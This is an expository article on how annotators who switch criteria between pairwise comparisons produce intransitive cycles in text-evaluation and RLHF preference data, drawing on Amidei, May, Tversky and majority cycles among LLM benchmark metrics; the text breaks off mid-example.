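# Criterion consistency in relative human judgments: how changing criteria distorts preference annotation

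## Relative judgments, criteria and transitivity

A set of human judgments has criterion consistency when the judge made all of them by the same standard. The issue arises whenever people compare two things at a time, such as when they decide which translation is better or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. A judge who compares one pair of texts by grammar and the next by fluency has answered two different questions, but whoever collects the answers will usually treat them as answers to the same question. These answers can contradict each other even if the judge's opinion of each text's grammar and fluency never changed. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) raised this problem for the evaluation of computer-generated text and proposed a new way to measure a judge's consistency.

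### Scoring one text or comparing two

A program writing for a railway might produce the sentences "Snow delayed the train" and "The train ran late because of snow". An evaluator can ask a judge to score each sentence on its own, say from 1 to 5 for grammaticality. Each score is an absolute judgment. The evaluator can instead show the judge both sentences and ask which is better. The answer is a relative judgment, also known as a pairwise preference.

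Neither sentence contains a mistake, so a sensible judge would presumably give both a 5. If the judge is instead asked to compare them and the task calls for a strict preference, the judge has to choose on some basis other than grammar. If the task allows a weak preference, the judge can declare a tie. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) brought the notation economists use for preferences to text evaluation. In this notation, A ≻ B means that the judge strictly prefers A, A ∼ B means that the judge is indifferent, and A ⪰ B means that the judge considers A at least as good as B, which covers both cases.

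Both designs are in current use. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had 20 people compare the same 600 pairs of app screens on a four-point scale with no neutral option, to force a choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, included "about the same" as the middle option, and 148 of the 821 usable judgments were ties. People differ a good deal in how often they choose a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, each annotator's share of ties ranged from zero to about a quarter, and those who tied more often agreed less with the group.

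### Why evaluators turned to comparisons

Rating scales are hard to use well. A judge may struggle to decide whether a text is a 3 or a 4 for clarity, two judges may mean different things by a 4, and some people avoid the ends of any scale. *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) points out that evaluators mostly want to know which of several systems is best, which is a relative question. The paper reports three pairs of experiments. In each pair, one group of judges rated texts singly, and another group saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The table gives the agreement between judges as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all judges rank the systems alike.

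| Texts | Criterion | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | Clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 |
| | Fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 |
| | Readability | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | Adequacy (clarity of reference) | 0.471 | 0.573 |
| | Fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 |

For clarity, comparisons do better than ratings every time. For fluency and readability, the two methods differ little, and ratings do slightly better in two cases. Belz and Kow report judges' agreement with themselves only for the Wikipedia texts, where the pattern is the same. Self-agreement rises with comparisons from 0.53 to 0.69 for clarity but does not improve for fluency (0.72 against 0.71). They suspected that the fluency result was partly due to the experiment's design, in which judges compared each system only with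 the human original.

The clearest argument for comparison comes from the descriptions of furniture and faces. When judges rated these one at a time on a slider without numbers, differences between judges explained more of the variation in adequacy scores than differences between systems did. With comparisons, the effect of the judge almost disappeared. Comparisons also found more statistically significant differences between systems. For adequacy, they found 19 of a possible 28, while ratings found 7. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison experiment had 3.5 times as many trials. The main drawback of comparison is the number of trials it needs. Judges compare faster than they rate, but comparing every pair of ten systems means covering 45 pairs.

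As late as 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky described comparison as uncommon in text evaluation, where most researchers still averaged ratings. Comparison is now the normal method in the training of language models. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the first model towards responses that the second one scores highly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), common practice is to train on relative orderings and keep any ratings as side information. Training therefore depends heavily on what people mean when they choose one response over another.

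### What a criterion is

The criterion is the property on which the judge is to compare the items. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, catalogued 114 criteria from surveys of 933 evaluation experiments. They suggest identifying an evaluation's criterion by asking what counts as a better system in that evaluation. A better system produces texts with fewer grammatical errors if the criterion is grammaticality, and texts that flow better, so that a reader can follow them without having to stop, if it is fluency.

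One sentence can be more grammatical than another but less fluent. "The train that the passengers whom the guard had counted boarded was late" is grammatical, but most people will need to read it twice. "The trains was late again, so most of us gave up and walked home" reads easily despite the error in its third word. A judge can prefer the first sentence for its grammar and the second for its fluency without contradiction.

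Now suppose that the program's task was to report an hour's delay, and it wrote, "The train left on time and everyone was home for dinner." The sentence is grammatical and fluent but false. A judge of overall quality would probably put it last, but might not if they couldn't check the facts or took the question to be about style. "Overall quality" lets the judge decide which properties count and how much. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had to add a separate category for such holistic judgments when they sorted the criteria used in 3,334 papers on text generation into an earlier version of the same catalogue in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* Even so, the label "overall quality" is popular. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counted 40 papers that used it.

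Grammaticality and fluency are also different kinds of criteria. Belz and colleagues class grammaticality as a correctness criterion, meaning that errors can be counted and a text with none cannot be more grammatical. They class fluency as a goodness criterion, a type that usually mixes several factors and has no such maximum. Two people who disagree about a sentence's fluency may not be able to settle it by pointing to a mistake, the way they could with its grammar.

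In practice, researchers often fail to keep criteria distinct. One evaluation in the catalogue defined fluency as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", which is just grammaticality, and in the chatbot survey nearly half the uses of "fluency" meant grammaticality or naturalness. A more careful definition does not necessarily help. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines fluency in detail, covering correct grammar, absence of repetition, common usage and clear meaning. A judge who follows this definition exactly could attend to grammar in one pair and repetition in the next, and still be judging fluency both times. Whether an evaluation has one criterion therefore depends partly on how finely the criteria are divided.

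### Transitivity and cycles

Transitivity is the rule that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Comparisons based on a single number per item, such as height, are transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. For example, if a judge compares texts only by their number of grammatical errors, and counts correctly, the judgments must be transitive.

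The smallest set of items on which judgments can violate transitivity is a triple, three items compared in all three pairs. The simplest violation is a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the judge may declare ties, answers can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Someone may see no difference between A and B or between B and C and still prefer A to C, perhaps because two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

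Transitivity lets an evaluator turn a judge's preferences into a ranking. Amidei uses a result from measurement theory that holds for any finite set of items: if the preferences are transitive and cover every pair, each item can be given a number so that the order of the numbers matches the preferences. One way to get these numbers is to count how many other items each item beats. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the counts are 2, 1 and 0, and they serve as absolute scores obtained from relative answers. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every count is 1. No other numbers can match these preferences either, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

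### Agreement with others and with oneself

The usual check on human judgments is whether different judges give the same answer. But high agreement does not show that the judges applied the intended criterion. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that annotators can agree while all misreading a concept in the same way. They add that agreement may not mean much for preferences, since two people with different tastes ought to disagree.

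Intra-annotator consistency, which Amidei calls intraobserver agreement, is how well one judge's answers fit with that same judge's other answers. Differences of taste between people do not affect it. The standard way to measure it is test-retest, in which the judge sees some of the same items again some time after the first round and the evaluator counts how often the answer is the same.

Few researchers test whether annotators repeat their own judgments. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported such a test. They also ran their own on four labelling tasks, with two weeks between rounds, and people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the 50 items in each task, so easier material would probably give a higher figure. Those annotators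 labelled single items, whereas *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test on pairs of chatbot answers. Ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of them, or 68%. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer "much" better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly", which is not far from chance. With so few cases the exact rates mean little, but the result led the researchers to test their models only on the "much better" pairs.

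Retesting costs money because the evaluator pays for each item twice. The textbook on human feedback estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 as of 2026, and sometimes more than $10, so repeating 10,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 or more. Judges also drop out, and of the 30 people who began the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 finished both rounds. No interval between rounds is ideal, because judges may remember their first answers after a few minutes, and consistency declines over longer intervals, according to two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues review. Some of that decline may come from judges changing their minds. Amidei adds, following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, that longer sessions make people careless and tired, and that tired people relax their standards.

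A more basic limitation of test-retest is that a judge can pass with the wrong criterion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and may repeat every answer. A judge who decides one pair by grammar and another by fluency also passes if they do the same two weeks later. Test-retest compares each answer only with its own repetition, so it cannot detect conflicts between answers to different pairs.

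### Amidei's proposal

Amidei proposed taking triples from a single round of annotation and checking whether the judge's three answers for each triple are transitive or conflict with one another. The score is the proportion of triples that are transitive, corrected for the share that would be transitive by chance. Judges don't have to return for a second session, which reduces the expense and the risk that fatigue or the passage of time distorts the result.

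The saving depends on the study already having triples. The chatbot-memory study had only two answers per question, so it had no triples, and a retest was the obvious check. In the app-screen study, each of 100 screens had four versions, and every participant compared all six pairs of versions. This gave four triples per screen and 400 per participant without any extra comparisons.

Amidei added that the measure requires the judge to use the same criterion throughout. If a judge prefers one sentence to a second and the second to a third for their grammar, but the third to the first for its fluency, the three answers form a cycle even though none of them is at fault. For the same reason, Amidei considered the measure less appropriate for very general criteria such as overall quality, where judges may look at different aspects of different items. In Amidei's view, such intransitive answers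 are not strictly a failure of the judge's internal consistency.

The paper is theoretical. Amidei illustrated the calculation with made-up answers from three imaginary judges and left "an extensive study and evaluation" of the idea to future work. The paper has no data on how often real judges change criterion or how many of their cycles result from these changes.

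## How a change of criterion produces a cycle

Amidei doesn't write out the three sentences in the example of a judge who decides two pairs by grammar and the third by fluency, but these would fit:

- s1: "The train that the passengers whom the guard had counted boarded was late."
- s2: "The train that the passengers boarded were late."
- s3: "The trains was late again, so most of us gave up and walk home."

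s1 has no grammatical errors, s2 has one ("were") and s3 has two ("was" and "walk"), so the order by grammaticality is s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3. Most people would find s1 the hardest to read. Suppose that this judge also thinks s2 flows slightly better than s3. The order by fluency is then s2 ≻ s3 ≻ s1.

Both orderings are transitive. From best to worst, the order is s1, s2, s3 by grammaticality and s2, s3, s1 by fluency. A cycle can arise when the judge takes some answers from one ordering and some from the other.

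| Pair | Better by grammaticality | Better by fluency | Criterion the judge uses | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | s1 | s2 | Grammaticality | s1 |
| s2 and s3 | s2 | s2 | Grammaticality | s2 |
| s1 and s3 | s1 | s3 | Fluency | s3 |

The recorded answers form a cycle: s1 over s2, s2 over s3, s3 over s1. This is apparent intransitivity, meaning that the answers are intransitive although the judge's ordering on each criterion is transitive. The cause is criterion switching, which is deciding different pairs in one task by different criteria. An evaluator who sees only the last column cannot tell this judge from one who is confused about grammar.

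### When two criteria can produce a cycle

Switching between two criteria can produce a cycle only if the criteria disagree on at least two of the three pairs.

A cycle can occur only if the two criteria disagree on at least two of the three pairs. If they agree on all three, the answers match a transitive ordering whichever criterion the judge uses. If they disagree on only one pair, say s1 and s2, the answers for the other two pairs are the same by either criterion. All three answers then match the grammaticality ordering if the judge compares s1 and s2 by grammaticality, or the fluency ordering if the judge compares them by fluency. Both orderings are transitive, so the answers cannot form a cycle.

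Two disagreements are also enough to produce a cycle if the judge switches criteria on the right pair. Suppose the order by grammaticality is s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3. A fluency ordering that keeps s1 above s3 can differ only in where it puts s2, and moving s2 to the top or bottom changes just one pair. Criteria that disagree on two or three pairs must therefore disagree about s1 and s3. If the judge compares s1 and s3 for fluency and the other two pairs for grammaticality, the result is the cycle s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3 ≻ s1.

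For any three texts, switching between grammaticality and fluency cannot produce a cycle if the most grammatical text is also more fluent than the least grammatical one.

Ties make it easier to violate transitivity, because the two criteria no longer have to favour opposite sentences. Suppose that none of the three sentences contains an error, so they all tie on grammaticality, and that their order by fluency is s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3. A judge who compares s1 and s2 for fluency and the other pairs for grammaticality will answer s1 ≻ s2, s2 ∼ s3 and s1 ∼ s3. These answers do not form a cycle, but they are intransitive, because s1 beats s2 although both tie with s3. Evaluators who allow ties are likely to meet this case when most of their texts are free of errors.

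### How often random switching produces a cycle

Suppose a judge flips a fair coin before comparing each pair, and uses grammaticality for heads and fluency for tails. This is random switching, in which the choice of criterion does not depend on the pair. If the order by grammaticality is s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3, there are six possible orders by fluency.

| Order by fluency | Pairs on which the criteria disagree | Chance of a cycle |
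|---|---|---|
| s1 ≻ s2 ≻ s3 | None | 0 |
| s1 ≻ s3 ≻ s2 | s2 and s3 | 0 |
| s2 ≻ s1 ≻ s3 | s1 and s2 | 0 |
| s2 ≻ s3 ≻ s1 | s1 and s2, s1 and s3 | 1/4 |
| s3 ≻ s1 ≻ s2 | s1 and s3, s2 and s3 | 1/4 |
| s3 ≻ s2 ≻ s1 | All three | 1/4 |

The zeros follow from the two-pair condition. In the order s2 ≻ s3 ≻ s1, used in the train example, s2 beats s3 whatever the coin shows. A cycle therefore requires heads when s1 is compared with s2 and tails when s1 is compared with s3, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The order s3 ≻ s1 ≻ s2 gives the same probability for the same reason. When fluency fully reverses the order, all eight possible sets of answers are equally likely, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction.

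If grammaticality and fluency are unrelated, the six orders are equally likely, and the overall chance of a cycle is 3/4 divided by 6, or 1/8. A judge who guesses produces a cycle in 1/4 of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, a count Amidei also gives. So a judge who picks the criterion at random for every pair produces half as many cycles as one who guesses, and seven in eight of their triples look consistent. In the study of app screens, where each participant's answers contained 400 triples, a judge who switched criteria this way would produce about 50 cycles and a guesser about 100.

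In some triples the coin lands the same way three times, so the judge never switches criteria. Leaving these triples out raises the share that show a cycle only from 1/8 to 1/6, because the judge uses both criteria in 3/4 of triples and 1/8 is a sixth of 3/4.

That ratio stays the same for a judge who switches less often. If the judge uses fluency for a share *p* of the pairs, the chance of a cycle is *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the last three orders in the table, or *p*(1 − *p*)/2 overall. The chance that the judge uses both criteria within a triple is 3*p*(1 − *p*). A judge who uses fluency on one pair in ten therefore mixes the criteria in 27% of triples but produces a cycle in only 4.5%.

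Real criteria are usually related. Grammatical errors tend to make a text harder to read, so the more grammatical of two texts is often also the more fluent. With a fair coin, the chance of a cycle is 1/4 times the share of triples in which the least grammatical text is more fluent than the most grammatical one. That share is 1/2 for unrelated criteria. If it falls to 1/5, only one triple in twenty shows a cycle. Switching between related criteria also does less harm to the results, because the same text usually wins on both.

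These figures hold only if a coin toss decides the criterion. They don't apply to a judge who follows a threshold rule, such as judging by fluency only when two texts are nearly equal in grammar, because the criterion then depends on the pair.

### Weighted sums and majorities

A judge can use several criteria without switching between them by combining them in the same way for every pair. Whether cycles can still occur depends on how the judge combines them.

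A judge can combine grammaticality and fluency in a weighted sum by scoring each text on both, multiplying each score by a fixed weight, and adding the results. The judge then prefers the text with the higher total. These preferences cannot form a cycle, for the same reason that comparisons of height can't. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, similarly point out that someone who first decides what each option is worth in cash, and then takes the most valuable, will always choose transitively.

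The guarantee depends on the weights staying fixed. An annotator who switches criteria in effect changes the weights, putting all the weight on grammaticality for one pair and all of it on fluency for the next. A smaller shift, such as from 60% grammaticality and 40% fluency to the reverse, can also cause a cycle if the texts are evenly balanced.

Another way to compare items is to prefer whichever wins on more criteria. This can produce a cycle when there are three criteria, but not when there are two, because an item then wins a majority only if it wins on both. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives the example of comparing three universities on three criteria of roughly equal importance.

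| | Research | Teaching | External impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| University B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| University C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A beats B on research and impact, B beats C on research and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and impact. These judgments form a cycle, although the ranking on each criterion is transitive and the judge applied the same majority rule every time. The two criteria that make up the majority change from pair to pair.

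The cycle arises because deciding each pair by a majority of criteria doesn't take into account the size of each difference. In every pair, the winner is one place ahead on two criteria and two places behind on the third. If the judge added up the places instead, each university would get 6, and the three would tie. Counting research double would put A first, B second and C third. No fixed weights would produce a cycle.

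Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe majority rule as one of a class of rules in which the judge takes the difference between two items on each criterion, converts it into a measure of advantage, and adds up the advantages. If a difference of two places always counts exactly twice as much as a difference of one, the rule is a weighted sum. Under majority rule, each counts as one win. Threshold rules, which count a small difference as zero, also belong to this class.

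Demanding a larger majority does not remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine one option beating another on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, which makes it very tempting to call the first option better. With twelve options, however, even a rule that requires a win on at least eleven criteria can lead to a cycle. This happens if the options are ranked from 1 to 12 on the first criterion and the top option moves to the bottom for each further criterion. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every criterion except the second, where 2 is first and 1 is last. In the same way, option 2 beats option 3, and so on up to option 12, which beats option 1.

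### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May tried a similar arrangement on people. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May argued that utility theory, which requires transitive preferences, fails to describe many real economic choices because people choose by numerous criteria. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

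| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Candidate A beats candidate B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, and all 17 chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as they would under majority rule, which picks the candidate who wins on more criteria. May took this as evidence that these students were using majority rule. The other 45 gave transitive answers, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

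The number of cycles is weak evidence by itself, because about 15 or 16 of the 62 students would have produced a cycle if all of them had guessed. The direction is much stronger evidence. Guessers would produce cycles in each direction equally often, so the chance of 17 cycles all going the same way would be 1 in 65,536.

But the direction of the cycles doesn't distinguish majority rule from random switching. A student who picks one of the three attributes at random for each pair would make the choice favoured by the majority of attributes 2/3 of the time, because two of the three attributes favour it. This student would produce the majority cycle with probability 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. If 17 such students produced cycles, all 17 cycles would go in the majority direction about one time in seven. May's result therefore fits a fixed majority rule, but random switching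 could explain the 17 cycles almost as well.

The study was also small and informal, and the answers had no consequences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that most students avoided the cycle, either by treating one attribute as decisive or by trading one off against another. They add that systematic cycles are hard to obtain with choices of this kind, partly because people who notice that their choices form a cycle tend to look for a way out of it.

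### Majority cycles in tests of language models

Even when the criteria are measurements and no human judge takes part, majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such cycles in the results of language models on MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects. They treated each metric, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter that ranks the models. On the questions about formal logic, three of the models had these results, where shorter times and lengths are better:

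| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of output (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Ranking the models by their average place across the metrics would avoid the cycle, but a model's average place depends on which other models are in the comparison. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models this way and then added one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of two models already there. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. A weighted sum of the original scores doesn't have this problem, but it requires someone to decide how much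 accuracy a second of waiting is worth.

Gordienko and colleagues found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if it had at least one cycle anywhere, so this figure does not measure how common cycles were. The search covered every set of three metrics out of six and every set of three models with complete data, or around 30,000 combinations per subject if no data are missing. In a separate test on chosen and randomly drawn sets of three models and three metrics, majorities were transitive 98.3% of the time. Random rankings would have been transitive 94.4% of the time, so real metrics produced fewer cycles than chance. Larger sets of models gave cycles more chances to appear, and with nine models and three metrics, majorities were fully transitive in only 80% of cases.

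These results fit the distinction Klimenko (2015) draws in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* between a rule and the items someone applies it to. Intransitivity is "potential" if the rule allows it, whether or not it appears among those items. Majority rule always allows intransitivity, but it usually won't appear in a particular set of three models.

Intransitive majorities are much rarer when the metrics are similar. Gordienko and colleagues found practically none when all three metrics measured accuracy and differed only in how strictly they matched the model's answer to the correct one. When the metrics were one measure of accuracy plus time and length, 19% of the majority rankings were intransitive. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that a majority cannot cycle if no two metrics disagree on more than one pair of models, a condition closely related to the two-pair condition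 for switching. With three models, three different orderings can't all be within one pair of each other, so the metrics can produce at most two orderings. If there are two, they differ on a single pair, so the majority ranking matches one of them and is transitive.

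## What makes a judge change criterion from pair to pair

Judges are more likely to switch criteria because of the pair itself than at random. Two texts may differ plainly in grammar, while the next two hardly differ in it at all. Switching is pair-driven when features of the pair determine the criterion. The psychologist Amos Tversky described the classic case in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), a decision rule that makes people switch in a predictable way. He ran two experiments to see whether anyone follows it.

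### The lexicographic semiorder

The rule is to decide by the most important criterion, or by the second most important if the difference on the first is too small to matter. Tversky called this a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only if their first letters are the same. A semiorder is an ordering in which small differences count as no difference.

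Suppose a judge cares most about grammar, but ignores a difference of one point or less and then goes by fluency. Three sentences have these scores, where higher is better:

| Sentence | Grammar | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The judge's answers are as follows.

| Pair | Difference in grammar | Deciding criterion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Fluency | A |
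| B and C | 1 | Fluency | B |
| A and C | 2 | Grammar | C |

The result is a cycle. The judge followed a single rule that they could have written down beforehand, but fluency decided two of the pairs and grammar decided the third. This judge would produce the same cycle every time, whereas a judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time.

The scores follow the pattern of Tversky's example, in which an employer compares job applicants. The employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that IQ scores aren't perfectly reliable. If two applicants score within three points of each other, the employer therefore treats them as equally intelligent and chooses the more experienced one. A judge of grammar who is unsure whether a comma is an error has the same good reason to disregard small differences, and some annotation guidelines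 include such a threshold.

The rule produces cycles only when a triple meets two conditions. The best and worst sentences for grammar must differ by more than the threshold, with the middle sentence within the threshold of both, and fluency must rank the three sentences in exactly the opposite order to grammar. Grammar decides between the best and worst sentences in favour of the more grammatical one, so a cycle requires fluency to favour the less grammatical sentence in both of the other pairs. If grammar and fluency were unrelated, their orders would be fully opposed in only one triple in six. In real texts the two usually go together, so the proportion is probably lower.

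Tversky thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory, and gave the example of someone buying a car. The buyer starts with the simplest model at $2,089 and agrees to power steering for another $78, which seems negligible next to the price of the car. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. After several more steps the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may realise that they would rather have bought the simplest model than spent the extra $504.

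### The gambles experiment

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a single cycle may just be a slip. Tversky therefore defined someone as preferring A to B if they choose A more than half the time. The corresponding version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Random wavering around a transitive ordering doesn't violate this condition, provided there are enough repetitions to estimate the frequencies well.

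Tversky's first experiment used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The difference between $5.00 and $4.75 is obvious, while the difference between 7/24 and 8/24 of a disc is hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

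In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose between neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours but chose e over a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and faced every pair 20 times, mixed with choices between other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

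Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and for five of them the violations were large enough to reject the condition at the .05 level. One student chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose a over e only three times. The lexicographic semiorder described the students much better, and the same kind of test rejected it for only one of the eight.

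The spacing of the gambles affected how many people showed the pattern used to select the original eight students. Tversky tested 36 other students in a single session with these gambles and two altered sets. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and so easier to see. Eight did when the chances were the original ones but the prizes differed by steps of ten cents. The same person may therefore seem transitive or intransitive depending on which items the experimenter chooses.

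### The applicants experiment

The second experiment was closer to text evaluation, because the students were judging quality. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants, each described by a chart of percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The more able an applicant was, the lower their other two ranks were. After a first session with ten applicants, Tversky kept the 15 students who mostly favoured intellectual ability when the gap in ability was large and the other two qualities when it was small. Tversky then estimated the gap at which each student switched and constructed new sets of five applicants in which those next to each other in ability differed by less than that gap, and the most and least able differed by more.

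In the second session, each student judged every pair three times. Based on the majority answer for each pair, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. Tversky would have expected 19.9% from chance variation alone if the students had satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

The students' choices were far from random, although 30.7% is close to the 25% that guessing would produce. The maximum for five items is 50%. The students chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbours in ability, but the more able one in 43 of 45 choices between the most and least able.

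The instructions may have encouraged the result. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor and that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. The employer's threshold rule rests on these same two premises.

### What the selection of subjects limits

Tversky selected people who had already shown the pattern, so neither experiment measures how common it is. Ten of the 18 students in the gambles study and 21 of the 36 in the applicants study did not qualify. The cycles in the main sessions came from new choices, so selection did not create them, but "five of eight" should not be read as a rate for people in general. The items were also unusual, because Tversky made the criteria conflict and spaced the items to suit the rule. Seven earlier studies that Tversky cites, including May's on marriage partners, had found no significant violation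 of weak stochastic transitivity.

Tversky was open that he was testing whether reliable intransitivity could be produced at all, and under what conditions. His experiments support the view that it can be, although later researchers have disputed how strong the evidence is. For text evaluation, the experiments make it plausible that some judges switch criteria based on a threshold, but they don't show how many do.

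### Participants did not notice their cycles

After the gambles study, one student accurately described the threshold rule, which was to take the higher prize when the gambles are close and the better odds when they are far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In the applicants study, none of the 15 realised that their preferences were intransitive. A few flatly denied it and asked to see the record. One of them said there must have been a mistake, but then agreed that the threshold rule was a reasonable way to choose and admitted to probably having used it before.

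Tversky suggested several reasons why people overlook cycles in their own preferences. They regard transitivity as a matter of logic, so they are reluctant to believe that they have violated it. They can attribute a conflict to a change of taste. And in ordinary life they seldom compare C with A after giving up A for B and B for C, because by then they have usually stopped thinking about A. An annotator who judges hundreds of pairs in random order is similarly unlikely to notice that three widely separated answers form a cycle.

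### Cycles when every criterion counts

Tversky showed that choices can be intransitive even when the judge uses all the information in every pair, whereas most explanations, including the lexicographic semiorder, assume that people ignore some of it in some pairs. In his additive difference model, a general description of the kind of rule that Bar-Hillel and Margalit later discussed, the judge converts the difference on each criterion into an advantage and adds up the advantages. A larger difference always gives a larger advantage, and swapping the items reverses the advantage without changing its size. The judge considers x at least as good as y if φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) ≥ 0, where δᵢ is the difference between x and y on criterion i and φᵢ is the function that converts it into an advantage. The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case, in which the function for the main criterion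 is zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

Tversky's theorem gives the conditions under which these preferences are transitive for all possible items, assuming that the functions are continuous:

- With one criterion, they are always transitive.
- With two criteria, they are transitive only if both functions have the same shape, apart from a change of unit.
- With three or more criteria, they are transitive only if every function is a straight line, so that twice the difference always counts exactly twice as much. The rule is then a weighted sum.

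If one extra point for grammar exactly makes up for two fewer for fluency, a judge is indifferent between a text that scores 2 for grammar and 6 for fluency and a text that scores 3 and 4. The judge is also indifferent between the second text and one that scores 4 and 2. Transitivity then requires indifference between the first and last texts, so two points of grammar must make up for four of fluency. By the same argument, three must make up for six. The exchange rate must therefore be the same for differences of every size, which is possible if the two functions curve in the same way. With a third criterion, advantages on two criteria can combine to balance a disadvantage on the other, and Tversky proved that these balances hold for differences of every size only if the functions don't curve at all.

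Sentences A, B and C show how a cycle can arise when the functions have different shapes. Suppose serious grammatical problems bother the judge disproportionately, so the advantage for grammar is the square of the difference in grammar, while the advantage for fluency is 0.75 times the difference in fluency.

| Pair | Advantage for grammar | Advantage for fluency | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 for B | 1.5 for A | A |
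| B and C | 1 for C | 1.5 for B | B |
| A and C | 4 for C | 3 for A | C |

This is the same cycle as before, but the judge considered both grammar and fluency every time and had no threshold. If the advantage for grammar were simply the difference, A would beat C by 3 to 2 and the cycle would disappear. It would also disappear if the judge squared the differences for both criteria.

With three criteria, squaring all the differences no longer helps. Consider three texts with scores for grammar, fluency and clarity.

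| Text | Grammar | Fluency | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 5 |

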